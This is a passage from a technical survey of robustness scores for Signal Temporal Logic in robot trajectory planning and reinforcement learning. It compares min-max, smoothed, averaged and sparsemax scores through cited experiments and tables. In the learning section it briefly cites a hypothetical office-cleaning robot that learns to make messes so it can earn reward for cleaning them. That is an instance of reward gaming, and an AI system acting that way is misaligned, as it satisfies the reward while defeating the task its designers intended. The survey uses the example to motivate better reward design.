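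The station is a sphere with a radius of 0.2 metres. At 5 metres per second, the quadrotor would cross it in 0.08 seconds, which is too short to charge a battery but would satisfy the formula as long as one of the planner's samples fell inside the sphere. The example is only meant to test the solver, but its formula leaves out most of what "charging" means.

Checking the formula more finely in time allows shorter visits. In *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), Uzun and Açıkmeşe plan a 12-second flight through three regions, each 1 metre across. The planner chooses its inputs at seven points, 2 seconds apart. A method that checked the formula only at those points would require the vehicle to be inside each region at one of them. Their method also checks the trajectory between the points, so the vehicle may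 enter and leave a region between two of them. They present this as an advantage, and for safety limits it clearly is, because the same check catches collisions between points. For "eventually", it removes a minimum visit duration that the coarse sampling had imposed by accident.

A path that barely satisfies a requirement to avoid a region grazes the region's edge. In one experiment in *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026), a planner minimized effort with a robustness threshold of zero, and its path touched the forbidden region.

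*Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019) scores "eventually" by adding up the margins of all successful instants, which rewards longer visits. Its program first finds any plan that satisfies the formula, then maximizes this score, and finally lowers the plan's cost until the score has fallen to a threshold chosen by the user. Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues write that with a small threshold, the cost is almost optimal and the plan "minimally satisfies" the formula. The last stage can thus undo most of what the second achieved.

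A threshold above zero works well when the engineer knows which errors to expect. *Continuous-Time Control Synthesis for Multiple Quadrotors under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) derives a bound on how far each quadrotor can stray from its planned path. The plan's score must at all times exceed this bound plus a safety margin for the quadrotor's size. This uses the perturbation guarantee as intended, but a visit that meets the threshold can still be very short.

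### Many plans share the highest score

When the score is the objective, the optimizer keeps raising it past zero. But in many tasks the score has an upper limit, which a large set of plans can reach.

In a variant of the first example, x must lie between 5 and 7 at some step up to step 5. The score is then the distance from x to the nearer edge of that range at the best step. It can't exceed 1, the value at x = 6. The table shows three plans that score 1.

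| x at steps 1 to 5 | Behaviour | Score | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8, 6 | arrives at the deadline | 1 | 7.2 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | arrives at once and stays | 1 | 36 |
| 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 | passes through without stopping | 1 | 45 |

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta found such ties in their 2019 paper on the arithmetic-geometric mean, an average-based score. They planned a route for a robot that must stay in its starting area for five steps, visit one region between steps 6 and 10 and another between steps 11 and 15, and always avoid an obstacle. The solver Gurobi maximized the standard score and returned two different trajectories, both scoring 1. This is the maximum because the regions measure 2 by 3 and 2 by 2, so no point in either is more than 1 from the nearest edge. Once the robot has been that deep inside each region for one step, longer visits can't raise the score.

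Mehdipour and colleagues report that the robot visited each region only at the last step allowed, which was step 10 for the first and step 15 for the second. Unlike in the first example, the robot can't have arrived late to save effort, because the objective had no effort term. An earlier arrival would have scored the same, so the solver's choice was arbitrary. When the researchers maximized the average-based score instead, the robot was in the first region at steps 9 and 10. Part of this difference may come from the method, since Gurobi needed a linearized model of the robot, while the average-based planner used gradient ascent on the original model.

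The visits also stay brief when a smooth approximation replaces the exact minimum and maximum. In a second task, the robot had to visit one of two regions by step 5 and a third region between steps 6 and 10. Continuing the optimization raised the plan's exact score from 0.461 to 0.778 by moving the route deeper into the regions, but the robot still spent only one step in each. The average-based plan spent two steps in the first region and three in the last.

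The task of Haghighi and colleagues shows a similar contrast over a longer run. A quantity must enter the range from 2 to 4 and the range from −4 to −2 within every four steps. The controller uses model predictive control, so it makes a plan, carries out only the first step and then plans again from the new state. When the controller optimizes the smoothed standard score, the quantity visits both ranges on time but doesn't stay in them, and it overshoots them three times. With the cumulative score, it tends to stay in each range as long as the schedule allows. Both runs satisfy the requirement despite the overshoots, because the formula doesn't limit the quantity between visits.

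### Adding effort to the objective

In practice, a planner often combines the two uses. Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025), in *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, require a non-negative score and also include the score in the objective, which is to minimize

effort − α · score,

where α is a weight chosen in advance. (Their effort term can also penalize aspects of the robot's state, such as its speed.) If the effort term is zero, the planner looks for a trajectory with the highest possible score.

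An effort term breaks many of the ties, but in favour of the plan that uses the least effort. Of the three plans in the last table, that is the one that arrives at the deadline.

The weight α also has to be large enough to raise the score above 0. In the first example, where x must reach 5 or more, a score of s takes a control effort of (5 + s)²/5. At s = 0, a small increase in the score raises the effort by about twice as much, so if α is 2 or less, the best plan just reaches 5. Above 2, the best score is 2.5α − 5. Setting α = 2.2 therefore gives a score of 0.5 and a plan of 1.1 at every step. This is the same plan that a threshold of 0.5 produced, and it still has only one sample above 5.

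### Are the brief visits more fragile?

A short visit is a problem only if something can go wrong with it. Mehdipour and colleagues tested this on a point that moves in a plane by up to 1.5 per step in each direction. The point had to visit one square between steps 1 and 5 and another between steps 6 and 10. Each square had sides of length 1, and there were no obstacles.

One plan maximized a smoothed version of the standard min-max score. It spent one step in each square, passing through the centres at steps 3 and 6. The other plan maximized the average-based score and spent two steps in the first square and three in the second. Mehdipour and colleagues then added random noise to the inputs of both plans and ran 100 simulations at several noise levels. The smoothed min-max plan failed 58% of the time and the average-based plan 41%.

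If each percentage comes from 100 runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. So the average-based plan does seem to withstand noise better, but it still fails often, probably in part because the controller doesn't correct errors. The noise in each input shifts the position at every later step, so a run that misses the square at one step is likely to miss it at the next. Extra steps in the square would help more if the error at each step were independent.

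The test is weaker evidence about the standard score itself. The task was small, with two regions and ten steps, and the losing plan was found by maximizing a smooth approximation rather than the exact minimum and maximum. The plan's exact score was 0.5, the highest possible for a square of this size, so a planner using the exact score could have returned the same plan or one of the many others that score 0.5, including plans with longer visits. How often such a planner would fail depends on which of the tied plans its solver finds.

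*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2019) replaces the minimum in "always" with a mean. This score is not sound, because it can be positive even when the signal violates the limit at one instant. A controller that maximized only the mean could therefore choose a plan that violates the formula. To prevent this, the method uses the mean only to choose between plans and adds separate constraints that require the plan to satisfy the formula. In one of the paper's examples, this left larger margins in the predicates than maximizing the standard score did.

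### When the worst moment is already in the past

Ties become more harmful when a robot replans while moving. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must reach a goal within 20 seconds while avoiding two walls and a person. The robot starts at a gap between the walls that is 0.2 metres wide, so its margin there is 0.1. The score of "always avoid" is a minimum over the whole journey, including the part already travelled. From then on, no plan can score more than 0.1, and all plans that keep every later margin above 0.1 tie at that score.

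The formula treats the person as a circle with a radius of 0.5 metres. When the planner maximizes the standard score, the robot's planned path passes 0.13 metres from the circle's edge. Going further around the person would not raise the score. The person may move, but the planner assumes at each step that they will stand still.

Ilyes and colleagues propose a score called *robustness-to-go*, which replaces each past margin with plus infinity if the predicate was true and minus infinity if it was false, then computes the usual minima and maxima. The narrow start then no longer limits the score, and the planned path stays 0.79 metres from the person. Future instants can still tie, because the new score is as local as the old one. However, the critical instant now lies in the part of the journey that the robot can still change.

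They compared three objectives in simulations where the person or the target region moved at random. Each percentage comes from 50 runs.

| Task | Standard score | Robustness-to-go | Average-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay within 1.5 metres of a moving point for 20 seconds | 80% | 96% | 98% |
| reach the goal while avoiding the walls and the person | 68% | 74% | 72% |

The improvement on the first task is substantial. On the second, the three results differ by at most three runs out of 50, which could easily be due to chance. The sturdier behaviour also required longer paths. On the first task, successful runs averaged 5.1 metres with the standard score, 5.7 with robustness-to-go and 6.9 with the average-based score.

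Ilyes and colleagues still consider it reasonable to optimize the standard score, and so improve the most critical point, when a robot makes one plan and follows it without correction. Averages can obscure that point. In the second task, the robot with the average-based objective steered closer to the walls at the start because good margins later made up for it. Its successful runs had a mean standard score of 0.046, compared with 0.077 for the standard objective.

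Robustness-to-go does not discourage short visits and may even encourage them, because once the robot has entered the goal, that part of the formula counts as settled and drops out of the score. In an example from Ilyes and colleagues, the robot entered the goal, went no deeper and left, whereas the average-based score kept it there longer. They defend leaving by arguing that no later disturbance can undo a completed visit, so further effort on it may be wasted. That is a good argument if the robot only had to touch the goal, for example to trigger a sensor. If it was supposed to wait there for a passenger, the formula was missing that requirement.

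## How well does the score work as a reward for learning?

A planner needs a model of the robot. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, to increase the total reward. If the reward is carelessly written, the program may earn it without doing the task as intended. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, repeat the example of an office-cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it picks up and may learn to make a mess first. They propose writing the task as a formula and using its robustness as the reward, so that a positive reward means the robot has met the requirement.

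Robustness also gives partial credit. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) compares two goals for a learner: maximizing the probability of satisfying the formula and maximizing average robustness. If no policy can satisfy the formula, every policy scores zero on the first goal, and the learner may return any of them. Maximizing average robustness still leads the learner to the policy that comes closest to satisfying the formula. In two robot navigation simulations, the learner that maximized robustness did better on both measures.

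Jones and colleagues also prove that, for certain systems and "eventually" formulas, the policy with the highest average robustness is also the most likely to succeed. This isn't true in general. Suppose one policy scores 10 in three runs out of ten and −1 in the rest, while another scores 1 every time. The first has the higher average, 2.3 against 1, but succeeds less often. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) maximize the probability of satisfaction in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* and use average robustness only as an additional measure.

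### Shadowing

With min and max, a learner gets no credit for improving one of several equally weak parts. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the *shadowing problem*. Suppose a task has five parts that all score −1, and each random change to the policy makes each part slightly better or worse, with equal odds. The standard score rises only if all five improve, which happens in one try out of 32. A score that added up the changes would rise whenever at least three parts improved, which happens in half the tries.

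They therefore ask for an "and" with the *shadow-lifting property*, which means that when all parts have the same nonzero value, raising any one of them must raise the score. In symbols, if A(ρ₁, …, ρ_M) is the score of a conjunction of M parts, then ∂A/∂ρᵢ > 0 for every i wherever ρ₁ = … = ρ_M = ρ ≠ 0.

Three other properties fix how large this derivative is:

1. If A is idempotent, M equal parts have the score of one of them, so raising all of them from ρ to ρ + ε raises the score by exactly ε.
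2. If A is smooth there, the same change raises the score by ε times the sum of the M derivatives, for small ε. The derivatives must therefore add up to 1.
3. If A is symmetric, so that the order of the parts doesn't matter, the M derivatives are equal. Each is then 1/M.

The minimum is idempotent and symmetric but not smooth at ties, which is how it escapes this result.

The exception for zero is necessary because no "and" can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. If one part is 0 and the other is positive, soundness makes the score change sign as the part at 0 changes sign, so by continuity the score is 0 however large the other part is. The score therefore stays at 0 as the positive part shrinks to 0, so if the "and" were smooth where both parts are 0, its derivative with respect to that part would be 0 there. By the same argument with the parts swapped, the other derivative would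 also be 0. Raising both parts from 0 to a small ε would then leave the score at 0 to first order, but idempotence requires it to be ε.

Varnai and Dimarogonas settle for an "and" that may have kinks where parts tie for the minimum. They also want it to lie between the smallest and the largest part, and to be scale-invariant, so that multiplying every part by 10 multiplies the score by 10. Together with shadow-lifting, these properties mean that improving a part can lower the score. Near a change of sign, the score must closely follow the one part that is changing sign, so parts of −0.001 and 1 score about −0.001. By scale invariance, parts of −1 and 1,000 then score about −1. When both parts are −1, the score is also −1, and by shadow-lifting it rises as the second part starts to improve. It must therefore fall back to about −1 as the second part continues to improve to 1,000.

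Their own score has all these properties. It is a weighted average in which a part's weight shrinks exponentially as its score rises above the lowest score, measured relative to the size of that lowest score. The parameter ν sets how fast the weight shrinks, and when ν is very large, the result is close to the minimum. The table compares this score with the standard score and with the arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) of Mehdipour and colleagues, which averages the violations and counts satisfied parts as 0. It uses ν = 3, as in their experiments with the new score, and keeps one part at −1 throughout.

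| Other part | Standard | AGM | Varnai and Dimarogonas |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.6 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.92 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.97 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.00 |

The new score rewards a part for scoring slightly above the weakest one, but not for scoring far above it. It was designed to help a search, and it does little to distinguish strong behaviour from weak. Five parts with scores of 1, 10, 10, 10 and 10 still get almost exactly the same overall score as five parts that each score 1.

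### Too much credit for partial progress

In the case study of Varnai and Dimarogonas, a robot moves in a plane at a speed of at most 1. It starts midway between two small circular regions and must visit each every 4 seconds, using little energy. One schedule of visits is feasible, but a similar-looking one would require the robot to cover a distance of 1.11 in one second, which is slightly too fast.

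The learning method tries random variations of a controller and moves towards the ones with the lowest cost, which includes a penalty for negative robustness. The experiment varied how strongly a separate feedback controller steered the robot towards the feasible schedule. The table shows how many of 25 runs found a feasible solution.

| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
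| Standard | 21 | 25 | 25 |
| AGM | 12 | 7 | 23 |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 15 | 25 | 25 |

In successful runs, the new score led to a satisfying controller 20 to 25% sooner than the standard one. Without guidance, however, runs with the standard score found the feasible schedule most often. The gap between 21 and 15 runs could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that shadow-lifting makes a search more reliable.

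The AGM score also has the shadow-lifting property, but it did worst. Varnai and Dimarogonas conjecture that it rewards partial progress too much, so a learner can get a good reward by improving some parts a lot and become stuck in a local optimum where the others still fail. They also suspect that jumps in the score hurt learning. If one of two parts is at 3 and the other rises through 0, the AGM score jumps from 0 to 1. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

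Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization*, compared six scores on a simulated Panda robot arm. The arm had to visit three regions, one between seconds 3 and 4, one between seconds 8 and 10, and one between seconds 13 and 15. The researchers used two black-box optimizers (Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES) to tune nine numbers that set the durations and end positions of three movements. As in reinforcement learning, the optimizer gets one score per attempt, but it doesn't produce a policy that reacts to what happens.

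The table shows the results for the optimizer with the higher success rates. The success rate is the share of attempts that met all the constraints.

| Score | Shadow-lifting? | Success rate | First successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 12.7% | 75 |
| Log-sum-exp approximation | no | 10.0% | 68 |
| Sound smooth approximation | no | 29.9% | 33 |
| Combined space and time score | yes | 9.9% | 85 |
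| AGM | yes | 20.0% | 39 |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | yes | 27.4% | 51 |

With the other optimizer, no score succeeded more than 6.7% of the time, and the combined score never succeeded. The best result in the table is three times the worst, so the choice of score seems to matter, but shadow-lifting doesn't predict which scores do well. The results come from a single task, and Dhonthi and colleagues call them initial. They note that the smooth scores need tuning for each problem.

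### One reward at the end, or one at every step

Besides shadowing, learning from robustness is hard because the score depends on the whole trajectory. Li and colleagues could therefore give it only at the end of an episode, without indicating which actions earned it. The score still worked well enough for a simulated arm with three joints that had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. The learner improved faster than with hand-written rewards and ended with higher robustness, although this measure favours a policy trained on it.

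Longer tasks are harder to learn. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) splits a formula into subgoals, assigns each one a time, and rewards the learner at every step. The paper measures what each component contributes on ten tasks in which a point moves in a plane. The learner also received the current time and progress flags, except in the last two rows.

| Reward | Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
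| robustness at the end | time and flags | 11.7% |
| plus a penalty for entering forbidden regions | time and flags | 46.9% |
| plus the penalty and the distance to the current subgoal | time and flags | 84.6% |
| plus the penalty and the distance | time only | 47.5% |
| plus the penalty and the distance | none | 11.4% |

The full method reached 89.0%. Robustness alone was a poor reward here, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem is masking, because the distance reward removes sparsity and masking together. That reward is the predicate margin of the current subgoal. It arrives at every step, and no other part of the formula can hide it. The last row also shows that a good reward is not enough, since a learner that can't tell which regions it has already visited does as badly as one trained on robustness alone.

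One could also compute robustness before the episode ends. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) handles unfinished episodes with the score intervals used in online monitoring. Bozkurt and colleagues tested a reward of this general kind, with a robustness value at every step, in five simulated environments ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling a robotic hand. A position x had to exceed 3, later drop below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. A harder version also required x to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to a target.

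Learners trained on robustness received either up to 500 past observations or a recurrent network that could build its own memory. On the easier version they were competitive in one environment, but they did much worse when the timed requirement was added. Bozkurt and colleagues translate the formula into an automaton with a clock, which tracks which obligations are open and for how long. The learner earns a reward at each step spent in an accepting state. Learners trained with this reward satisfied both versions in nearly every run.

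A variant of the automaton that used only whether each predicate was true, not its margin, satisfied the formula about as often as the version with margins. The version with margins usually achieved higher robustness. In these tasks, then, tracking progress mattered far more for satisfying the formula than measuring the distance to each limit, which mainly increased robustness.

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, do not use the score in the reward. They construct a tube, a region that moves over time such that any trajectory inside it satisfies the formula. At each step, the learner gets a reward based on its distance from the tube's edge, and it needs to know only its state and the time. For a spherical tube, the reward is positive exactly when the robot is inside. For a box-shaped tube,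 they add up the margins of the separate dimensions. This prevents shadowing but loses soundness, because a positive reward at a given step no longer guarantees that the robot is inside the tube. For example, a robot that is 0.1 outside in one dimension and 0.5 inside in another earns a positive reward if the weights are equal.

### Learning from the derivative of the score

The strongest recent result in favour of robustness comes from a method that uses the score's gradient as well as its value. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) train drones and a robot arm in a differentiable simulator, so the learner can calculate how changing each action would have affected the score, even in a failed run. Because the exact minimum and maximum put the whole gradient on one instant, they train on a smoothed score and use the exact one only to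 judge success. They note that even smoothed gradients stay concentrated on a few critical steps and fade over long trajectories.

To address this, they train 64 policies at once. Similar policies share improvements, and a repulsive term keeps them from all becoming the same. The table shows average success rates over six training runs on three drone tasks. The dense reward, which a coding model helped write, gives credit for progress at every step.

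| Task | Robustness, 64 policies | Dense reward, same method | Robustness, one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait in one region, enter a second, return home | 87.7% | 45.2% | 0% |
| avoid, then enter, a region chosen at random | 71.9% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| hit a ball into a target | 11.3% | 0% | 4.0% |

With the same optimizer, robustness worked better than the dense reward on all three tasks. On the task with three regions, results varied widely between training runs, but two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and SAC, never succeeded with the dense reward. Agents can evidently use a score based on minima and maxima to learn a sequence of actions that they fail to learn from rewards for local progress.

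However, the zero in the last column means that following the gradient from a single starting policy never solved that task. Concentrated gradients may be the cause, but so may ordinary local optima, which a population also helps to avoid, and Zheng and colleagues did not test the two separately. The method also depends on the simulator. In tests by Meng and colleagues, a learner that follows the gradient of robustness did well on a robot arm but failed completely on a four-legged robot, probably because the simulator's gradients there were inaccurate.

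### How long learned policies stay

*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* trains a warehouse robot on a grid. In one task, the robot must reach a storage area and stay for two steps. The learned policy takes the shortest path there and stays until the end of the episode, much longer than the formula requires.

This happens because the method rewards the learner for every step it stays, which the standard score would not do. To get a reward for each step, the method replaces the maximum in "eventually" with (1/β) log Σ exp(βx), where x is the value at each step and β is 50. It then drops the logarithm and maximizes the sum. If x is 1 at each successful step, a second such step raises the approximated maximum by only about 0.014 but doubles the sum.

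In the other task, the robot must visit each of two loading stations at least once in every three steps throughout the episode. The policy leaves each station as soon as the robot has loaded or unloaded. These visits are momentary, but longer ones would make the robot late for the other station. Even with these short stops, the policy met the requirement in only about 65% of runs, compared with 96% for the storage task.

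## Do smoothing and averaging solve the problem?

A solver can handle minima and maxima exactly by adding yes-or-no variables. But *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) points out that this takes a new variable for every predicate at every time step, and the complexity grows exponentially with the number of variables. When Mehdipour and colleagues planned the 15-step route past an obstacle to two regions, the exact version had 70 such variables. Methods that follow a gradient work better on long tasks, but they need a score with a useful derivative.

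Researchers have changed the score in two ways. A smoothed score approximates the extreme value, which Halder and colleagues describe as trading exactness for tractability. An average-based score combines many margins instead of using the extreme value. Either change could separate weak from strong behaviours that receive the same min-max score.

### Log-sum-exp

Pant, Abbas and Mangharam, in *Smooth Operator*, designed controllers with a smoothed score built on a formula called log-sum-exp. For margins a₁ to aₘ, it uses

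smooth max = (1/k) · log(e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₘ)),

smooth min = −(1/k) · log(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₘ)),

where k is a positive number chosen in advance. The exponentials magnify the differences between margins, so the most extreme margin dominates the sum, and the logarithm undoes the magnification. The smooth maximum is never too low and the smooth minimum is never too high. Each is off by at most log(m)/k, and the error reaches that bound when all m margins are equal.

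Smoothing gives every sample some gradient weight, equal to its term's share of the sum. In the recorded drive from the first section, the margins below the limit of 120 were 36, 23, 12, 3, 7, 14 and 18. The table shows the smoothed score of "always below 120" for three values of k.

| k | Smoothed score (exact: 3) | Largest possible error | Gradient weight on the worst sample |
|---|---|---|---|
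| 1 | 2.98 | 1.9 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 1.83 | 6.5 | 70% |
| 0.1 | −7.3 | 19.5 | 36% |

At k = 1 the score is accurate, but nearly all the weight is still on second 15. Lowering k to 0.1 moves most of the weight to other samples, but then a drive that meets the requirement gets a negative score.

Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, note that people who train neural networks usually start with a small k and raise it as the optimization proceeds. (The paper calls its method a "masking approach", but it uses the word in a different sense. A mask there is an array of zeros and ones that selects the samples in an operator's window, so that a computer can process all the windows at once.)

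Log-sum-exp smoothing does little to discourage brief visits. For "eventually", n equal peaks score log(n)/k more than a single peak. Mehdipour and colleagues used k = 10, so a second step at the same height adds 0.07. In their test with two unit squares, the smoothed plan spent one step at the centre of each square and scored 0.292, which they describe as the maximum. By the formula, a second step at each centre would have raised the score to 0.36. The brief visits were therefore only nearly optimal, but the gradient toward longer visits was weak because a position half a unit outside a square has less than a thousandth of the weight of a position at its centre.

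### Positive scores for violations

The smooth maximum is higher than the true maximum, so it can make a violation look like a success. Suppose a signal must reach 0 at some point but stays at −0.1 for all 100 samples. With k = 10, the score is −0.1 + log(100)/10, or about +0.36.

Exact ties like this are unusual for "eventually", but Damera and colleagues show that "until" produces them by itself. For example, a robot may have to stay out of a zone until it picks up a part, with a time window for the pickup. If the robot enters the zone before the window opens, the intrusion counts against every candidate pickup time. As long as the pickup goes well, all n candidates tie at the same score, which is minus the depth of the intrusion. The smooth maximum adds log(n)/k to that score, so an intrusion shallower than log(n)/k gets a positive score.

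Damera and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated wheeled robot that must stay out of a red disk until it is in a green one. One route cuts 1.5 cm into the red disk, so its exact score is −0.015. The 21 candidates tie, and the log-sum-exp score is +0.024. When a planner minimizes effort while keeping the log-sum-exp score at 0 or more, it returns a route that cuts 5.8 cm into the red disk.

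One safeguard is to demand a smoothed score larger than the worst possible error. Another, which Damera and colleagues call the *sound log-sum-exp*, subtracts log(m)/k from every smooth maximum. Gilpin and colleagues keep the log-sum-exp minimum and replace the maximum by a weighted mean,

smooth max = (Σ aᵢ·e^(k·aᵢ)) / (Σ e^(k·aᵢ)),

which can never exceed the largest margin. If "not" applies only to predicates, a positive score then proves that the signal satisfies the formula. Any STL formula can be rewritten in this form.

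A positive value of this smooth score proves satisfaction, but a satisfying signal can still get a negative value. A planner that relies on the score will therefore reject some good plans. The problem is worse for a falsifier, which treats negative values as counterexamples and so can report false ones. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis, 2023) therefore proposes a smooth score with the opposite guarantee, under which a negative value proves a violation. The paper also derives error bounds for whole formulas, so an engineer can choose k based on how much error the task can tolerate.

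A smooth score can be sound and still depend mostly on one point in time. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (Uzun, Elango and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a vehicle that must enter a circle at one of nine points along its route. The vehicle starts at a fixed point and can move at most 1.5 per step, so its second point, one step from the start, can't reach the circle. But in the initial route that point is the closest to the circle, and the score of Gilpin and colleagues, with k = 25, puts almost all the gradient on it. The optimizer keeps pulling the second point towards the circle and never satisfies the requirement, although a later point could have reached the circle easily.

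Starting with a small k might help here too, but Uzun and colleagues object that changing k as the algorithm runs complicates it and may undermine its proof of convergence.

### Averaging the margins

The arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) score of Mehdipour and colleagues uses different rules for satisfied and violated formulas. It first scales the N margins aᵢ to lie between −1 and 1.

| Formula | If satisfied | If violated |
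|---|---|---|
| always, and | (product of all (1 + aᵢ))^(1/N) − 1 | mean of the margins, with positive ones counted as 0 |
| eventually, or | mean of the margins, with negative ones counted as 0 | 1 − (product of all (1 − aᵢ))^(1/N) |

Counting positive margins as 0 before averaging keeps the score negative when the requirement is violated, which a plain mean does not guarantee. Instants with positive margins can't cancel a violation, but they can make it look smaller because they still count in the average.

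Under "eventually", the three signals that exceeded their limit by 0.5 at four steps, two steps and one step all had a standard score of 0.5, but their AGM scores are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. AGM also separates the two signals that tied at 0.1 under "always", giving 0.41 to the one that came near its limit once and 0.1 to the one that stayed near it throughout. For continuous signals, Mehdipour and colleagues replace the means over samples with means over time, computed by integration.

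The signal with the AGM score of 0.41 still has a margin of only 0.1 at one step, so a disturbance of 0.11 there makes it fail. The standard score of 0.1 reflects this, but the AGM score doesn't. Gilpin and colleagues describe the AGM score as an underestimate of standard robustness. That is true for a satisfied "eventually", where a mean can't exceed the maximum, but a satisfied "always" scores at least the minimum and usually more. The AGM score therefore loses the perturbation guarantee for limits that must always hold, where engineers most often rely on that guarantee.

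Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2024), in *Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic*, turn the choice between extremes and averages into a matter of degree. As Damera and colleagues restate it, the score for d parts joined by "and" is

(mean of aᵢᵖ)^(1/p) if all parts are positive,

−(mean of |min(aᵢ, 0)|^q)^(1/q) otherwise.

The first line becomes the geometric mean at p = 0. The score approaches the standard one as p goes to minus infinity and q goes to infinity. Its sign is correct for every choice of p and q.

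Both scores have kinks where a margin changes sign. Uzun and colleagues remove the kinks by squaring the margins and adding a tiny constant, which keeps the sign of the score exact. With their score, the vehicle with nine points reaches the circle, because every point gets some weight while none is inside, and nearer points get more. So when the second point can't get any closer, the others keep moving until one is inside.

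However, the weights change as soon as one point enters the circle. The deepest point inside then gets the largest weight, and points still outside have a derivative of zero. The gradient therefore doesn't move those points toward the circle, even though the score would rise if another one entered. This smooth average helps more when the optimizer is stuck before the first visit than when the trajectory leaves the circle too soon.

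### Brief violations and long visits

Averaging can also make a deep but brief violation look trivial, which the minimum doesn't do. Suppose a robot in a workspace 10 metres wide must always avoid an obstacle, and its distance is scaled so that 10 metres is 1. In 100 samples, the robot is 1 metre inside the obstacle once and well clear of it otherwise. Its minimum margin is −0.1, but its AGM score is −0.1/100, or −0.001. A robot that stays 1 centimetre inside the obstacle for all 100 samples gets the same score. The negative sign still correctly indicates a violation in both cases.

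In the table, p and q are the orders of the generalized mean. The last column is for a signal that satisfies "always" with one margin of 0.1 and 99 margins of 0.5.

| Score | One violation of 0.1 in 100 samples | One narrow margin in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| standard | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| AGM | −0.001 | 0.50 |
| generalized mean, p = 0 and q = 1 | −0.001 | 0.49 |
| generalized mean, p = −10 and q = 10 | −0.063 | 0.16 |

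The last row is much closer to the standard score, but only because the extreme value again has most of the influence. Someone has to decide how much a long violation should count relative to a deep one, and p and q only express that decision. Damera and colleagues report that the 2024 paper on generalized means itself describes a score based only on the most critical time as suitable for safety-critical control.

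Small negative scores also cause practical trouble because numerical solvers accept small constraint violations. In the test with the red disk, the generalized mean with p = 0 and q = 1 gave a score of −0.0001 to the route that cut 1.5 cm into the disk. The solver's constraints held to within 0.0003, so an error of that size could hide the whole intrusion.

With "eventually", the mean has the opposite effect and gives longer satisfaction a higher score. Suppose a drone has 100 steps in which to photograph a site, and one step within range is enough. A single step with a margin of 0.5 scores 0.005. Ten steps with a margin of 0.1 score 0.01, so the longer visit at the edge of the range gets the higher AGM score. If the range turns out to be 0.2 shorter than expected, only the one-step visit still produces a photograph. The longer visit is safer against a disturbance that affects only one step.

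The mean treats "or" the same way. Two options with margins of 1 and 1 score 1, while margins of 1 and 0.2 score 0.6. This is useful if the second option is a backup. If either option alone is enough, the score rewards a planner for spending effort on an option it doesn't need.

### Sparsemax

In October 2026, Damera and colleagues proposed a smoothed score to address a problem with both log-sum-exp and averages. The longer a task lasts, the less gradient weight falls on a short violation. Under an average, each violating sample's weight is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples. Under log-sum-exp, each harmless sample gets a small share of the weight, and in a long task these shares add up and leave less for the violation.

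The new score uses an operator called *sparsemax*. To approximate the maximum of m margins, it chooses non-negative weights p₁ to pₘ that add up to 1 and make

(p₁a₁ + … + pₘaₘ) − (γ/2)(p₁² + … + pₘ²)

as large as possible. The first bracket favours putting all the weight on the largest margin. The second is a penalty for concentrating it, and the parameter γ sets the size of this penalty. The best compromise gives each margin the weight

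pᵢ = max(aᵢ − θ, 0)/γ,

where the threshold θ is set so that the weights add up to 1. Margins at or below the threshold get a weight of exactly zero. The minimum works the same way with the signs reversed.

With γ = 10, the operator assigns this drive's sample at second 15 a weight of 0.7, because the margin there is 3, and the sample at second 20 a weight of 0.3, because the margin there is 7. The other five samples get a weight of 0 because their margins are 12 or more, above this drive's threshold of 10.

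Damera and colleagues shift the result by a constant so that it never exceeds the exact minimum or maximum. The drive then scores 2.1 instead of 3. The error at one operator is at most (γ/2)(1 − 1/m), which is below γ/2 for any number of samples. For a whole formula, the errors add up along the path from the predicate to the top of the formula, and "until" contributes two of them. An engineer therefore knows the largest possible error before the optimization starts. Since the smoothed score is a lower bound, a plan with a smoothed score of at least 0.2 also has an exact score of at least 0.2. The averages don't guarantee this, because they preserve only the sign.

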